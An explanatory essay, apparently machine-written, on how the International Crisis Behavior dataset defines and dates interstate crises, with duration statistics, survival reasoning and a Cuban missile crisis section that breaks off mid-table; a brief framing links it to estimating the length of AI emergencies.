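# How long international crises last: durations in the International Crisis Behavior dataset and what they imply for AI emergencies

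## What does the dataset count as a crisis, and how does it date the beginning and the end?

In the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, political scientists catalogue confrontations between states. For each one, they record what set it off, which governments thought they were in danger, what those governments did and how the danger passed. Michael Brecher of McGill University and Jonathan Wilkenfeld of the University of Maryland founded the project in 1975, and Patrick James and Kyle Beardsley direct it today. The current release, Version 16, dates from 2025 and covers 1918 to 2021. According to the project, it contains 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors, which are states whose leaders believed they were in a crisis. The researchers give each crisis a start date and an end date, and the durations range from days to years.

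Such a record is useful to anyone who has to guess how long the next crisis will last. A common way to estimate the length of a future event is to see how long similar past events took. Forecasters call those past events a reference class. A family planning a kitchen renovation, for example, can ask how long the builder's last twenty kitchens took. But any event belongs to many classes. The Berlin blockade of 1948–49 was both a crisis between states and a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the two classes may well give different estimates. Narrowing the class makes its cases more similar to the new one but leaves fewer of them, and nobody has a formula for the right width. An AI emergency, meaning an event that an AI system causes or carries out and that calls for urgent action by more than one government, has few direct precedents, so ICB's 512 crises are an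 obvious substitute. Whether they are a good one depends on which events the researchers counted as crises and how they dated the beginning and end of each.

### Who built the data, and from what

According to its *Project Info* page, the International Crisis Behavior Project exists because scholars in the mid-1970s had little systematic knowledge of how Soviet leaders perceived crises, of crises outside Europe, or of crises that weak states experienced. Between 1978 and 1985, the researchers coded the crises of 1929 to 1979. They then coded those of 1980 to 1985, and went back to 1918–1928 only between 1989 and 1992. A coder might therefore be working on events more than sixty years old, with memoirs in print and some archives open, or on events only a year or two old, with much less evidence.

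The data come in two files, one with a row for each international crisis and the other with a row for each state in each crisis. Coders fill in dozens of variables per row, and the project also publishes a prose summary of every crisis. Gartzke, Lindsay and colleagues (2022), who turned these summaries into a dataset of individual moves and events, call them "very high-quality", though Wilkenfeld co-wrote the paper and so is partly praising his own project.

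New versions of the ICB files add crises and revise older entries. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, the documentation of Version 4, counted 434 crises and 956 actors. Version 11, which runs to 2013, had 470 crises and 1,036 actors, according to the *International Crisis Behavior Project* page of CIDCM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. In 2003 the two founders warned users that corrections to earlier cases would "on occasion substantially change the coding of individual cases", and they advised deleting all older versions. Version 11 and Version 16 both followed a systematic review of past coding. Two studies that cite ICB can therefore give different durations for the same crisis. The rules below come from the two Version 4 codebooks, one for each file. Brecher, Wilkenfeld, Beardsley, James and David Quinn wrote a new codebook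 for Version 16, which is the one to use for calculating durations from the current files.

### What counts as a crisis

ICB uses one definition for a single state and another for the confrontation as a whole. A state is in a *foreign policy crisis* when its highest-level decision-makers perceive three things, all of which stem from a change inside or outside the country:

1. a threat to basic values;
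2. finite time in which to respond to that threat;
3. a high probability that the state will become involved in military hostilities.

Whether a state is in crisis depends on what its leaders perceive. A government that expects an invasion is in crisis even if it is wrong, and it is not yet in crisis if it has not noticed its neighbour preparing to invade. The "basic values" under threat can be of many kinds. In the examples that Brecher and Wilkenfeld give, Italy's invasion threatened Ethiopia's existence in 1934–36, Manuel Noriega's proclamation as head of government in Panama threatened American influence in 1989, and the threat between Mauritania and Senegal in 1989–91 was mainly economic. Many kinds of change can also set off the perception. The coders date the beginning of a crisis for Kenya to 15 February 1976, when the Ugandan president Idi Amin announced in a speech that large parts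 of Kenya and the Sudan historically belonged to Uganda.

An *international crisis* occurs when disruptive interaction between two or more adversaries changes in type and grows in intensity, with a high probability of military hostilities, and this challenges the existing structure of a global or regional international system. It begins when the first state enters a foreign policy crisis, even if no other state does. J. Joseph Hewitt and Wilkenfeld, in work that the International Crisis Behavior Project summarises, found 109 one-sided crises between 1918 and 1994, in which a state believed itself in crisis because of something an adversary had said or done, but the adversary saw no crisis. Version 4 has 412 crises up to 1994, so roughly a quarter were one-sided.

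Brecher's three conditions revise an earlier definition by the political scientist Charles Hermann, who studied crisis decisions in the 1960s. For Hermann, a crisis was a situation that threatened a government's high-priority goals, left it only a short time to decide, and took it by surprise. Brecher dropped the requirement of surprise, replaced "short" with "finite", and added the expectation of military hostilities. He reasoned that leaders can feel cornered by something they saw coming, and that a deadline can put pressure on them for months.

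The partition of Palestine fits his argument well. ICB dates a crisis for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria from 29 November 1947, when the United Nations General Assembly voted for partition. The Arab states attacked the newly proclaimed state of Israel 168 days later, on 15 May 1948. Their time was limited throughout but not short, and the vote was hardly a surprise, so the case might not qualify as a crisis under a strict reading of Hermann.

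The change from "short" to "finite" decision time matters for studying how long crises last. A definition that requires short decision time will tend to exclude slow confrontations, so the remaining cases will look brief partly because of how they were selected. A definition that requires only finite time includes the slow ones. Decision time is still different from crisis length, since a government may have two days to answer an ultimatum in a crisis that lasts a year.

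When a crisis occurs during a war, the third condition is trivial because hostilities are already certain. For these *intra-war crises*, the coders instead ask whether leaders perceived an adverse change in the military balance. They include only turning points, so a case can cover a short part of a longer war. The Battle of Britain crisis, for example, runs from 10 July to 15 September 1940, 67 days within a war of nearly six years. The dataset excludes confrontations that lack one of the essential conditions. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) collects these near crises in a separate dataset.

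### How coders set the two dates

For each state, a coder first looks for the trigger, which is the act, event or change that led its leaders to perceive threat, time pressure and a likelihood of fighting. Coders rely on what the decision-makers themselves indicated in diaries, memoirs, speeches and similar sources. The dataset records the date when the leaders perceived the trigger, which can be later than the date it happened. For example, the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba in 1970, but the American crisis begins on 16 September, with the intelligence reports of the construction.

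The coder then uses the same kinds of source to find the termination date, when the leaders' perception of threat, time pressure and war likelihood declined "toward the pre-crisis norm", in the words of Brecher and Wilkenfeld's codebook for single states. Relations do not have to return to normal, and the dispute does not have to be over. Sometimes the date is that of a visible event. For example, the dataset dates the end of a crisis between Pakistan and Afghanistan to 29 January 1962 because the frontier between them reopened that day.

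With a pair of dates for every state, the dates of the international crisis follow mechanically. The crisis starts with the earliest trigger among its actors, which ICB calls the breakpoint, and it ends with the latest termination, the exitpoint. If *b* stands for a state's trigger date and *e* for its termination date, and the crisis has *n* actors, then

crisis duration = max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) − min(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)

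in days. The variable that holds this number is BREXIT, short for breakpoint to exitpoint and older than the British referendum. In the Palestine case the first trigger is the vote of November 1947, although Israel's own crisis begins only on 15 May 1948, when it perceived the Arab attack. BREXIT counts from the vote.

The file for individual states has three more intervals. TRGRESRA is the response time, from a state's perception of its trigger to its major response. TRGTERRA runs from trigger to termination, and RESTERRA from major response to termination. The major response is the action that best captures the main thrust of the state's behavior, such as the American naval quarantine in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It need not be the state's first action. The coders date it to the day leaders formulated it or, if they cannot establish that day, to the day the state carried it out.

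All of these variables count in whole days. For the three state-level intervals, the trigger day, or the response day in the case of RESTERRA, counts as day 1. A response time of 1 therefore means that the government acted on the day of the trigger, whether it took ten minutes or twenty hours. A response time of 2 could mean twenty minutes, if the trigger came just before midnight, or almost forty-eight hours. From 2 upwards, a recorded value of *n* fits any real interval between *n* − 2 and *n* days. The definition of BREXIT mentions only elapsed days, without the day-1 convention, so a crisis that began and ended on one date would have a duration of 0 by subtraction and 1 by inclusive counting. This uncertainty is negligible for a crisis of several months but can be a large share of the duration of the shortest ones.

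When the sources do not give the day, coders record only the year and month. For the state-level intervals they then use "the closest approximation", and the codebook entry gives no fixed substitute such as the fifteenth. A mid-month guess can be off by about two weeks, so a crisis's duration can be off by about a month if the day is missing at both ends.

### The Berlin blockade as a worked example

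In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes the Western powers used to supply their sectors of Berlin, and the Americans and British responded with an airlift. *The Berlin Blockade (24 June 1948 to 12 May 1949)*, a collection of documents from the European research centre CVCE, uses the usual historical dates, which are 322 days apart.

Brecher and Wilkenfeld date the start of the Berlin crisis to 7 June 1948, before the blockade began, when Soviet leaders perceived a grave threat in the Western Allies' recommendation to integrate their occupation zones in Germany. *Berlin Blockade 1948-1949*, an entry on the military history site OnWar, reports that the Western governments published their plans for a West German state in June and introduced a new currency about two weeks later, and that the Soviet Union imposed the blockade the day after the currency arrived. Under ICB's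 perception rule, the Soviet Union was the first state in crisis because its leaders were alarmed before they imposed the blockade in response.

The four actors in the crisis are the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France. To show the arithmetic, the intervals below assume that all four governments felt the danger recede on 12 May 1949, the day the blockade ended, and that the blockade was the major Soviet response. These assumptions are not ICB's coded values.

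| Variable | What it spans | Calculation | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BREXIT | first trigger to last termination | 7 June 1948 to 12 May 1949, elapsed | 339 |
| TRGRESRA, Soviet Union | trigger to major response | 7 to 24 June 1948, trigger day as day 1 | 18 |
| RESTERRA, Soviet Union | major response to termination | 24 June 1948 to 12 May 1949, response day as day 1 | 323 |
| TRGTERRA, Soviet Union | trigger to termination | 7 June 1948 to 12 May 1949, trigger day as day 1 | 340 |

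The two shorter Soviet intervals add up to 341 days rather than 340 because both include 24 June. The 17 days before the blockade are 5 per cent of the total. If the Western governments perceived a crisis only when the blockade began, each of them was in crisis for 323 days, and only Moscow was in crisis for the full 339.

The end date is just as sensitive to the choice of actor. After the blockade, the four foreign ministers met in Paris until 20 June 1949. If one of the four governments had kept fearing war until then, the same formula would give 378 days, 39 more, even though the other three governments' perceptions would be unchanged.

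### Objections to the rules, and what the coders can reply

A date code such as 19480607 looks more exact than the evidence behind it. Leaders keep diaries selectively and write memoirs years later, often to defend what they did. The evidence is also better for some governments than for others. *The United States and the Berlin Blockade 1948-1949* (Shlaim, 1983), a book in the ICB series, studies American decision-making in detail. But the start date depends on what Soviet leaders thought, and when the project began, its founders listed Soviet crisis perceptions among the things that were poorly understood.

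End dates are less reliable than start dates because a trigger is usually an act on a particular day, while relief is often gradual. Coders can enter a state's outcome as "faded" if the crisis ended without agreement, surrender or any other clear event, and they then have to judge which day was the last. In April 1973, for example, Israel put its forces on full alert because it expected an Egyptian attack. The attack did not come, and Brecher and Wilkenfeld write that the crisis "subsided in late June".

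The coders could fairly reply that dating crises only by visible acts would lose more than it gained. The dates would be easier to check, but the Berlin crisis would start on 24 June, more than two weeks after the Soviet government became alarmed, and the Israeli case would start with an alert and have nothing to mark its end. For someone who wants to know how long governments spend under pressure, perception is the right thing to measure, even if the measurement is rough. The reviews before Versions 11 and 16 also checked old cases for inconsistent coding. Such reviews can make coders apply a rule in the same way, but they cannot supply missing evidence, such as a diary entry that was never written. An error of a week or so hardly matters for a crisis of several months, but it matters a good deal for one of ten days.

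The rule that the last actor ends the crisis has a different defect, which better sources would not cure. One nervous government can lengthen the whole case, and the more governments take part, the more likely it is that one of them will be slow. A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let *n* governments enter a crisis on the same day, and let the danger pass for each of them independently, with the same chance of passing on any day and an average of *m* days. The expected duration of the whole crisis is then

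*m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)

which is 1.5*m* for two governments and about 2.1*m* for four. Real governments are not independent, since the end of a blockade relieves everyone at once, so the true effect must be smaller. Version 16 has on average 2.2 actors per crisis. Still, part of any finding that crises with many participants last longer will come from the way BREXIT works.

The coders can answer that an international crisis is not over while one state still expects war, whatever the others feel. They also publish the dates for each state separately, so a user who dislikes the rule can use TRGTERRA to calculate how long the typical actor's crisis lasted. BREXIT is the natural measure of how long the international system stayed dangerous, but it overstates how long a particular government had to cope whenever that government came in late or calmed down early.

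It can also be hard to tell where one crisis stops and the next begins. Long hostilities between the same states often produce several ICB crises, and a state's crisis can be coded as ending when it spills over into another. When Brecher and Wilkenfeld extended the data to 2004 (*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, 2007), they held back the confrontations over the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes as pending, and remarked that each probably included several crises. A coder who enters such a confrontation as four shorter crises instead of one very long one lowers the average duration, although the history is the same. The definition gives some guidance, because a new crisis needs a new change that revives all three perceptions after they had begun to subside, but the coder still has to infer from the leaders' papers whether they had subsided enough.

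## How long have international crises lasted?

Crises between states usually last weeks or months. Chiba and Johnson's *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration* (2019) covers 255 crises between 1946 and 2001, with durations taken from Version 12 of the ICB data. The median duration was 70 days and the mean was about 146 days. The shortest crisis lasted 2 days and the longest lasted 1,462 days, or four years.

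These figures cover about half as many crises as Version 16 contains. Chiba and Johnson were studying how military coalitions affect bargaining, so they left out one-sided crises and kept only those in which at least two opposing states each perceived a crisis. Their sample also has nothing from the interwar years or the Second World War, and nothing after 2001. Leaving out one-sided crises probably raises the median a little, because a crisis may end sooner when only one government's fears have to subside. If a quarter of all crises are one-sided and these last two-thirds as long as the others, the median for the whole set would be about 63 days.

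### Why the mean is twice the median

Crisis durations are right-skewed. A crisis cannot last less than zero days, but it can last for years, so a few very long cases raise the mean by more than very short cases can lower it.

Iakhnis and James list start and end dates for near crises, in which leaders perceived a threat and finite time to respond but no high probability of fighting. For eight near crises that began in the 1970s, both dates are exact to the day.

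| Near crisis | States | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–NATO disagreements over the 1973 war | US, France | 24–27 October 1973 | 3 |
| Kidnapping of French schoolchildren | France, Somalia | 3–7 February 1976 | 4 |
| Skhirat coup | Libya, Morocco | 10–16 July 1971 | 6 |
| Quinteros asylum incident | Venezuela, Uruguay | 28 June–6 July 1976 | 8 |
| Sino-Soviet split | China, USSR | 27 November–16 December 1971 | 19 |
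| Meir's visit to Washington | Israel, US | 24 October–17 December 1973 | 54 |
| Bangui massacre | France, Central African Republic | 18 April–21 September 1979 | 156 |
| Baluchistan conflict | Afghanistan, Iran, Pakistan, Iraq | 10 February 1973–1 December 1978 | 2,120 |

The mean is 296 days, longer than seven of the eight cases. The median is 13.5 days, halfway between the fourth and fifth values. If the Baluchistan conflict had ended a year earlier, the mean would be 46 days lower and the median would be unchanged.

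A few very long cases also skew the ICB sample, though less dramatically. Two of the 255 crises lasted more than 1,000 days: the second Yugoslav crisis, which began in 1992, and the crisis in the Democratic Republic of Congo that began in 1998. These two crises, less than 1 per cent of the cases, account for about 7 per cent of the crisis days (at least 2,460 of roughly 37,200). Without them the mean would be 137 days or a little lower, and the median would hardly change.

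The median is the better starting point for guessing how long one new crisis will last. The mean is the right number for a foreign ministry planning its crisis staffing, because multiplying it by the number of crises gives the total time spent in crisis. Here the two-sided crises total 37,200 days over 56 years, so about 1.8 were in progress on an average day.

### How many crises end within a week or a month?

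The ICB data file has a duration for every crisis, so anyone who downloads it can count how many ended within a given time. Chiba and Johnson's published summary figures are enough for an estimate. They compared three standard curves for durations, and the log-normal fitted best in every version of their basic model. In a log-normal distribution the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve, so a crisis is as likely to last more than twice the median as less than half of it.

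The mean and the median together fix the whole curve. Its spread is

σ = √(2 × ln(mean ÷ median)) = √(2 × ln(146 ÷ 70)) ≈ 1.21

and the share of crises that have ended by day *t* is

Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 70) ÷ 1.21)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. For 30 days, the logarithm of 30/70 is −0.85, dividing by 1.21 gives −0.70, and 24 per cent of a bell curve lies below −0.70. So about a quarter of the crises should have ended within a month.

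The table compares these estimates with a direct count of near crises. Iakhnis and James list 68 near crises that began between 1921 and early 1992, and the count covers the 54 with exact start and end dates.

| | ICB two-sided crises, 1946–2001 | Near crises, 1921–1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 255 | 54 |
| Shortest | 2 days | 1 day |
| Lower quartile | 31 days (estimate) | 22 days |
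| Median | 70 days | 108 days |
| Mean | 146 days | 428 days |
| Upper quartile | 159 days (estimate) | 369 days |
| Longest | 1,462 days | 5,559 days |
| Ended within 7 days | 3% (estimate) | 17% |
| Ended within 14 days | 9% (estimate) | 22% |
| Ended within 30 days | 24% (estimate) | 31% |
| Ended within 90 days | 58% (estimate) | 46% |
| Ended within a year | 91% (estimate) | 72% |

The shortest and longest crises offer one check on the estimates, because they were not used to fit the curve. In a sample of 255 from this log-normal distribution, the shortest crisis should last about 3 days and the longest about 1,760. The real figures are close, at 2 and 1,462 days. The spread of 1.21 is also near the value of about 1.2 that Chiba and Johnson estimated from the individual cases. Their value is the spread that remains after allowing for coalitions and recurring conflicts, so the match is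 encouraging but does not prove the estimate is right.

The choice of curve matters most for the shortest crises. Chiba and Johnson also tried a Weibull curve, a common alternative in studies of duration, and it fitted less well than the log-normal. A Weibull with the same mean and median puts 56 per cent of crises within 90 days, almost the same as the log-normal, but it puts 13 per cent within a week, compared with 3 per cent for the log-normal. It also implies that eight or nine of the 255 crises ended in less than a day, whereas the shortest lasted two days. The log-normal figure for crises that end within a week is therefore more believable, though it is better read as "a few per cent" than as exactly 3.

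The skew also affects which crises people notice. A crisis that lasts a year is in the news on about 50 times as many days as one that lasts a week, so someone who looks up a crisis in progress on a random day is much more likely to find a long one. Under the fitted curve, the median length of a crisis found this way is about 300 days, more than four times the median of all crises. An official who judges by the crises that were under way while she was in office will probably overestimate how long the next one will last.

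### What the length so far says about the time remaining

A government that is, say, a month into a crisis wants to know how much longer it will last. Two tools from the study of durations help answer that question.

The *survival curve* shows the share of crises still running after a given number of days. Of the eight near crises in the 1970s, five were still running after a week, three after 30 days and one after a year, so the curve falls from 100 per cent to 63, 38 and 13 per cent.

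The *hazard rate* is the chance that a crisis still running today ends in the next short interval. Three of the eight near crises ended in the first week, so the hazard for that week was 38 per cent. One of the five still running ended in the second week, so the hazard for that week was 20 per cent. If *S*(*t*) is the survival curve and *f*(*t*) is the share of all crises that end on day *t*, the hazard is *f*(*t*) ÷ *S*(*t*).

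Whether a long crisis is nearly over depends on how the hazard, the chance that an ongoing crisis will end on a given day, changes with time. If the hazard is constant, a crisis on day 100 has the same expected time left as it had on day 1. If it rises, the expected time left shrinks as the crisis goes on. If it falls, the longer a crisis has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Chiba and Johnson found that the hazard rises quickly to a peak and then falls. In the curve fitted above, it peaks at a little over 1 per cent per day after about three and a half weeks.

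| Days so far | Share of crises still running | Chance of ending in the next 30 days | Median time remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 24% | 70 days |
| 7 | 97% | 28% | 66 days |
| 30 | 76% | 27% | 72 days |
| 90 | 42% | 21% | 97 days |
| 180 | 22% | 16% | 132 days |
| 365 | 9% | 11% | 194 days |

The median crisis lasted 70 days. Crises that had already lasted 30 days had a median of 72 days left, so a government that got through the first month could expect to wait about as long as it did at the start. After that, the expected wait grew. Half of the crises that lasted a year continued for at least another six months.

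A falling hazard does not show that crises become harder to end with age, though they may, for example because leaders have staked their reputations or armies have dug in. Suppose that half of all crises are easy and have a 5 per cent chance of ending each day, while the other half are hard and have a 0.5 per cent chance, and that these chances never change. On day 1 the average hazard is 2.75 per cent. By day 30 most of the easy crises have ended, and the average for those still running is 1.4 per cent. By day 90 it is below 0.6 per cent, since almost all the remaining crises are hard. A crisis's length so far is still useful for prediction, because it is evidence about which kind of crisis it is. But it does not show that the crisis would have been easier to end if diplomats had pushed earlier.

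Wars behave in a similar way but on a longer scale. *Durations of wars* (2026), a post on the statistics blog freerangestats.info, uses the Correlates of War data, a catalogue widely used by researchers, to estimate the total length of a war that has already lasted 74 days, as the war in Iran had at the time. The median is 261 days, and 80 per cent of such wars last between 95 and 1,752 days. For an ICB crisis that has reached day 74, the fitted curve gives a median total of 164 days and an 80 per cent range of 86 to 526. Both ranges are very wide. They are based only on past durations, so someone who follows the particular conflict should be able to make a better estimate.

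In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) tried to make better forecasts by using the events within a crisis. They trained a model on ICB's prose summaries of 475 crises to predict how many steps of a crisis remain, where a step is a sentence of the summary that reports at least one coded event. They made each prediction with a model that had not been trained on that crisis. Recent events generally changed the forecast more than older ones did. Recent news may therefore be more useful than the number of days elapsed for estimating the time remaining, although the model forecasts sentences, not days.

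Their summaries run from 2 to 68 steps, with a median of 13 and a mean of 15 (7,126 steps over 475 crises). The mean number of steps is about 15 per cent above the median, whereas the mean duration in days is more than double the median. A crisis that lasts ten times as long evidently does not have ten times as many reported events. Perhaps long crises contain long quiet stretches, or perhaps the people who wrote the summaries condensed them more. When Douglass and colleagues grouped the crises by the course of their forecasts, one group began to resolve and then returned to a high level of hostility, so a quiet month is weak evidence that a crisis is over.

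### What happens to the length under other rules

Other researchers count confrontations between states by different rules, which give different lengths. The main alternative to ICB is the Correlates of War project's dataset of militarized interstate disputes, which records threats, displays and uses of force. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller 2023) describes a recoded version covering 1816 to 2014. Gibler, Miller and a colleague had tried for years to get the original corrected, and the codebook reports that the project's team admits to thousands of errors in it. The Correlates of War team might dispute some of this, since the codebook presents one side of a long quarrel, but its examples are specific enough to check.

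A dispute or confrontation is a series of acts, so researchers can date it without knowing what any leader felt. It begins with the first militarized act and ends with the last one, with the implementation of a treaty, or a set time after certain acts such as a blockade. A state drops out after six months without a militarized event and re-enters if it acts again. For this reason, Syria enters and leaves the 1993–2014 confrontation between Lebanon and Israel several times.

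The rules can diverge widely, as this invented case shows. Border guards of one state fire on a neighbour's patrol on 1 March, and the last shots are exchanged on 20 March. Both governments continue to fear war until a meeting on 30 April. Another clash on 10 August causes little alarm.

- Under the confrontation rules this is one case of 162 days, from 1 March to 10 August, because the gap between clashes is less than six months.
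- If the August clash had not happened, the same rules would give 19 days.
- Under ICB's rules the crisis lasts 60 days with or without the August clash, because it ends when the fear subsides and the later clash does not revive it.

The confrontation rules can make a case shorter or longer than ICB's rules do. A single exchange of fire begins and ends on the same day, however long the alarm that follows, so the confrontation data should contain many very short cases. Repeated small clashes can produce very long ones, because each clash restarts the six-month clock. This is why the Lebanese–Israeli confrontation lasts over two decades. Confrontation durations therefore understate how long governments worry about war in some cases and overstate it in others.

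Even within a single dataset, the lengths can depend on how carefully the coders applied their rules. Gibler and Miller point out that the original data list a dispute between Germany and Belgium lasting 187 days, from 5 November 1939 to 10 May 1940, the day of the German invasion. The same data have Belgium taking part in the Second World War for 277 days, from 25 August 1939 to 28 May 1940, so anyone who uses both entries uncorrected counts the months before the invasion twice. Under the project's rules, a state that enters a war six months or more after it began has a separate dispute up to the day it enters, and only what happens afterwards belongs to the war. Belgium entered more than eight months after the war began, so the separate dispute is correct, but Belgium's part in the war should start on 10 May 1940 and last 18 days. The data also list a separate two-day dispute between Luxembourg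 and Germany, beginning on 9 May 1940, though British and French forces fought there too.

Gibler and Miller dropped the variables for each confrontation's maximum and minimum duration. They write that users can calculate both from the dates, but in many cases only the month is known. If the day is missing from both dates, a confrontation's shortest and longest possible lengths can differ by nearly two months. That much uncertainty is tolerable for a two-year confrontation but makes the estimate useless for a border skirmish.

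Iakhnis and James identify near crises by following ICB's procedures, but they don't require a perception that fighting is likely. The median near crisis lasted 108 days, longer than the 70 days of the median ICB crisis, though one would expect milder confrontations to be shorter. Including the 14 near crises with a missing day raises the median to between 113 and 121 days, depending on which lengths consistent with their dates are assumed. Near crises also varied more in length. About 17 per cent ended within a week, compared with an estimated 3 per cent of ICB crises, and 28 per cent lasted longer than a year, compared with an estimated 9 per cent.

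The fear of war seems to make both very short and very long crises less common. Many frightening incidents pass before anyone expects armies to move, so they never become full crises. Disputes that involve less fear of war can also last for years. Britain broke off diplomatic relations with Libya in April 1984 after the killing of the police officer Yvonne Fletcher, and Iakhnis and James date the end of that near crisis to July 1999, more than fifteen years later. States can live without embassies for that long, but keeping forces ready for war is expensive, so governments have a strong reason to resolve a crisis that requires it. This explanation is a guess, because the near-crisis data include the interwar years and the ICB sample does not, and 54 cases are few.

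Iakhnis and James also excluded near crises that became full crises. This shortens the typical length of those that remain, because longer disputes have more chances to escalate and be excluded. Without escalation, the median near crisis would presumably have lasted even longer than 108 days.

Wars are usually defined as conflicts with more than 1,000 military deaths, and reaching that number normally takes some time. A short clash that stops after a few hundred deaths is therefore not counted as a war. The median war lasted 261 days and the median crisis 164. Part of that difference comes from this rule and part from wars being harder to stop, but the two medians alone don't show how much is due to each.

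### Do eras, triggers or wars make a difference?

Of the 54 near crises with exact dates, only six began before the Second World War, and their median length was 15 days. The median was 228 days for the 23 that began between 1943 and 1959, and 40 days for the 25 that began between 1960 and early 1992. Including the cases whose dates lack the day changes the medians but not their order.

Confrontations appear to have become much shorter if the comparison starts in 1943, but if it starts in 1921, their length rises and then falls. Yet the three longest exactly dated near crises, at 2,120, 2,632 and 5,559 days, all began after 1970. The way Iakhnis and James found their cases may also have affected the result. Research assistants searched news databases month by month for possible near crises, and if those databases cover later decades better, small incidents of a few days would be easier to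 find for the 1970s than for the 1920s.

This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether ICB's full crises have become shorter. Only two of the two-sided crises in Chiba and Johnson's sample lasted more than 1,000 days, and both began in the 1990s, the last full decade the data cover. That doesn't suggest shortening, but two cases can't establish a trend or show how long typical crises lasted. The obvious test is to compare the median of BREXIT by decade in the Version 16 file, though it can mislead in some ways.

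The most serious problem is that recent crises which have not ended may be missing, like the Iranian and North Korean cases that Brecher and Wilkenfeld held back from the 2004 extension. Holding them back is sensible, but it removes long cases only from the most recent years. If crises follow the fitted curve, only 58 per cent of those that began 90 days before the data closed would be over, and the median length of those that had ended would be about 36 days. The crises recorded in the last few months of any such dataset will therefore tend to be short, even if crises in general are not getting shorter. An analyst can avoid this by treating the pending cases as "at least this long", which survival methods allow, or by ignoring the last few years.

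Changes in the cases themselves and in how researchers code them can also distort comparisons between decades. A rise in the number of participants per crisis would lengthen the median BREXIT even if each government's own crisis lasted just as long as before. A change in how researchers find endings can make disputes seem shorter. Gibler and Miller report that the Correlates of War team collected the fourth release of the dispute data from newspaper stories about how disputes began, and did not search for settlements. Missing codes for settlements became ten times as common as in earlier releases. If coders miss an ending recorded in a treaty, they may use the last reported clash instead, and recent disputes will seem to end sooner. Comparisons of dispute lengths before and after that change therefore need to be checked for this effect.

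ICB also sorts the events that triggered crises into nine types, including verbal acts, such as President Makarios's proposals to amend the Cypriot constitution in November 1963, economic acts, non-violent military acts and violent acts. Comparing crises by trigger is better than comparing them by whether any violence occurred. A long crisis has more days on which shooting might start, so violent crises would be longer on average even if violence had no effect on length. Comparing by trigger avoids this bias because the trigger is fixed on the first day. Chiba and Johnson faced the same problem with coalitions, many of which formed only after a crisis had begun. They split each of those crises into phases with and without the coalition, so that the days before it formed were not counted as coalition days.

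The nearest evidence, from Douglass and colleagues, is about violence during a crisis. In their model, intensive fighting is a sign that the crisis is near its end, while mobilization and declarations of war are signs that much of it is still to come. This does not mean that a crisis starting with an attack ends sooner. Length in their model is also measured in sentences, so it cannot be used to estimate a difference in days.

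Crises inside wars need separate treatment, because an intra-war crisis lasts only as long as one particular danger, while the war continues. ICB marks these cases with the variable IWCMB, and estimates of how long peacetime confrontations last should exclude them. Among the near crises with exact dates, four began during the Second World War, between neutrals, allies and countries trying to change sides: the disputes over Spanish tungsten shipments to Germany (95 days), Bulgaria's exit from the war (113 days), recognition of the Farrell government in Argentina (273 days) and Turkey's alignment (449 days). The dispute over Turkey ended in February 1945, when the war in Europe was nearly over. All but the tungsten dispute lasted longer than the median near crisis, but four cases from a single war are too few to show that wars prolong the disputes around them.

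## How long did the Cuban missile crisis last?

Historians usually say the Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, from 16 to 28 October 1962. Researchers who use the ICB data usually start from the same day but date the end to 20 November, which makes it 35 days.

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. Major Richard Heyser began to cross the island in a U-2 spy plane at 7:37 a.m. on 14 October, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972), an article from the CIA's journal. CIA analysts found a missile base in his photographs. According to the JFK Library, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told President John F. Kennedy about the base at 8:45 a.m. on 16 October. The missiles had been in Cuba for weeks by then, but an ICB crisis starts when leaders perceive the danger.

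The popular count ends on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his government would dismantle the missile sites. David Coleman, whose account in *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* begins the next day, writes that Kennedy and his advisers had wrestled with the problem for 13 days. That count includes both the first and last days, while subtracting the dates gives 12. *Thirteen Days*, the memoir by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, probably did more than anything else to popularize the number.

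Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing ICBe*, gathered 2,020 documents about the crisis and listed 51 details that each appeared in at least five of them. ICB's summary of the crisis includes only 17 of these, so readers of general histories and users of ICB have partly different events in mind. The researchers also call the start and stop dates of crises arbitrary, noting that the United States was already waging an undeclared campaign against Cuba before Cuba invited Soviet protection. That is fair about the history as a whole, but ICB's perception rule leaves less room for choice in dating a crisis, and ICB treats the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 as a separate case.

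### The week of secret deliberation

For the first six days, Khrushchev did not know that Kennedy had discovered the missiles. Kennedy protected this advantage by behaving normally. He kept campaign engagements in Connecticut on 17 October and in Ohio and Illinois on the 19th. On the 18th he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House and did not mention the photographs. When reporters worked out much of the story on the 21st, he persuaded their newspapers to hold it.

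Meanwhile a group of advisers, later known as the Executive Committee or ExComm, met several times a day. According to the CIA's collection of records from those days, *Part II Crisis October 16 28 Documents 46 107*, they met at 8:30 a.m. and again at 4 p.m. on 17 October. In between, the CIA's director, John McCone, saw Kennedy at 9:30 and briefed the former president, Dwight Eisenhower.

Doing nothing had little support. In recordings from 16 October quoted in Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Kennedy told the group that perhaps he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. Since he had said it would not allow them, he thought inaction would increase the risks. The options changed considerably within the week.

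| Date | What the advisers and the president discussed |
| --- | --- |
| 16 October | An air strike on the missile sites, a wider air attack or an invasion. Kennedy says that the United States will certainly remove the missiles. In the evening the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suggests a blockade. |
| 17 October | Whether to warn Khrushchev before striking. McCone argues that an attack without warning would invite comparison with Pearl Harbor. |
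| 18 October | Analysts report sites for longer-range missiles. Most advisers nevertheless move towards a blockade. |
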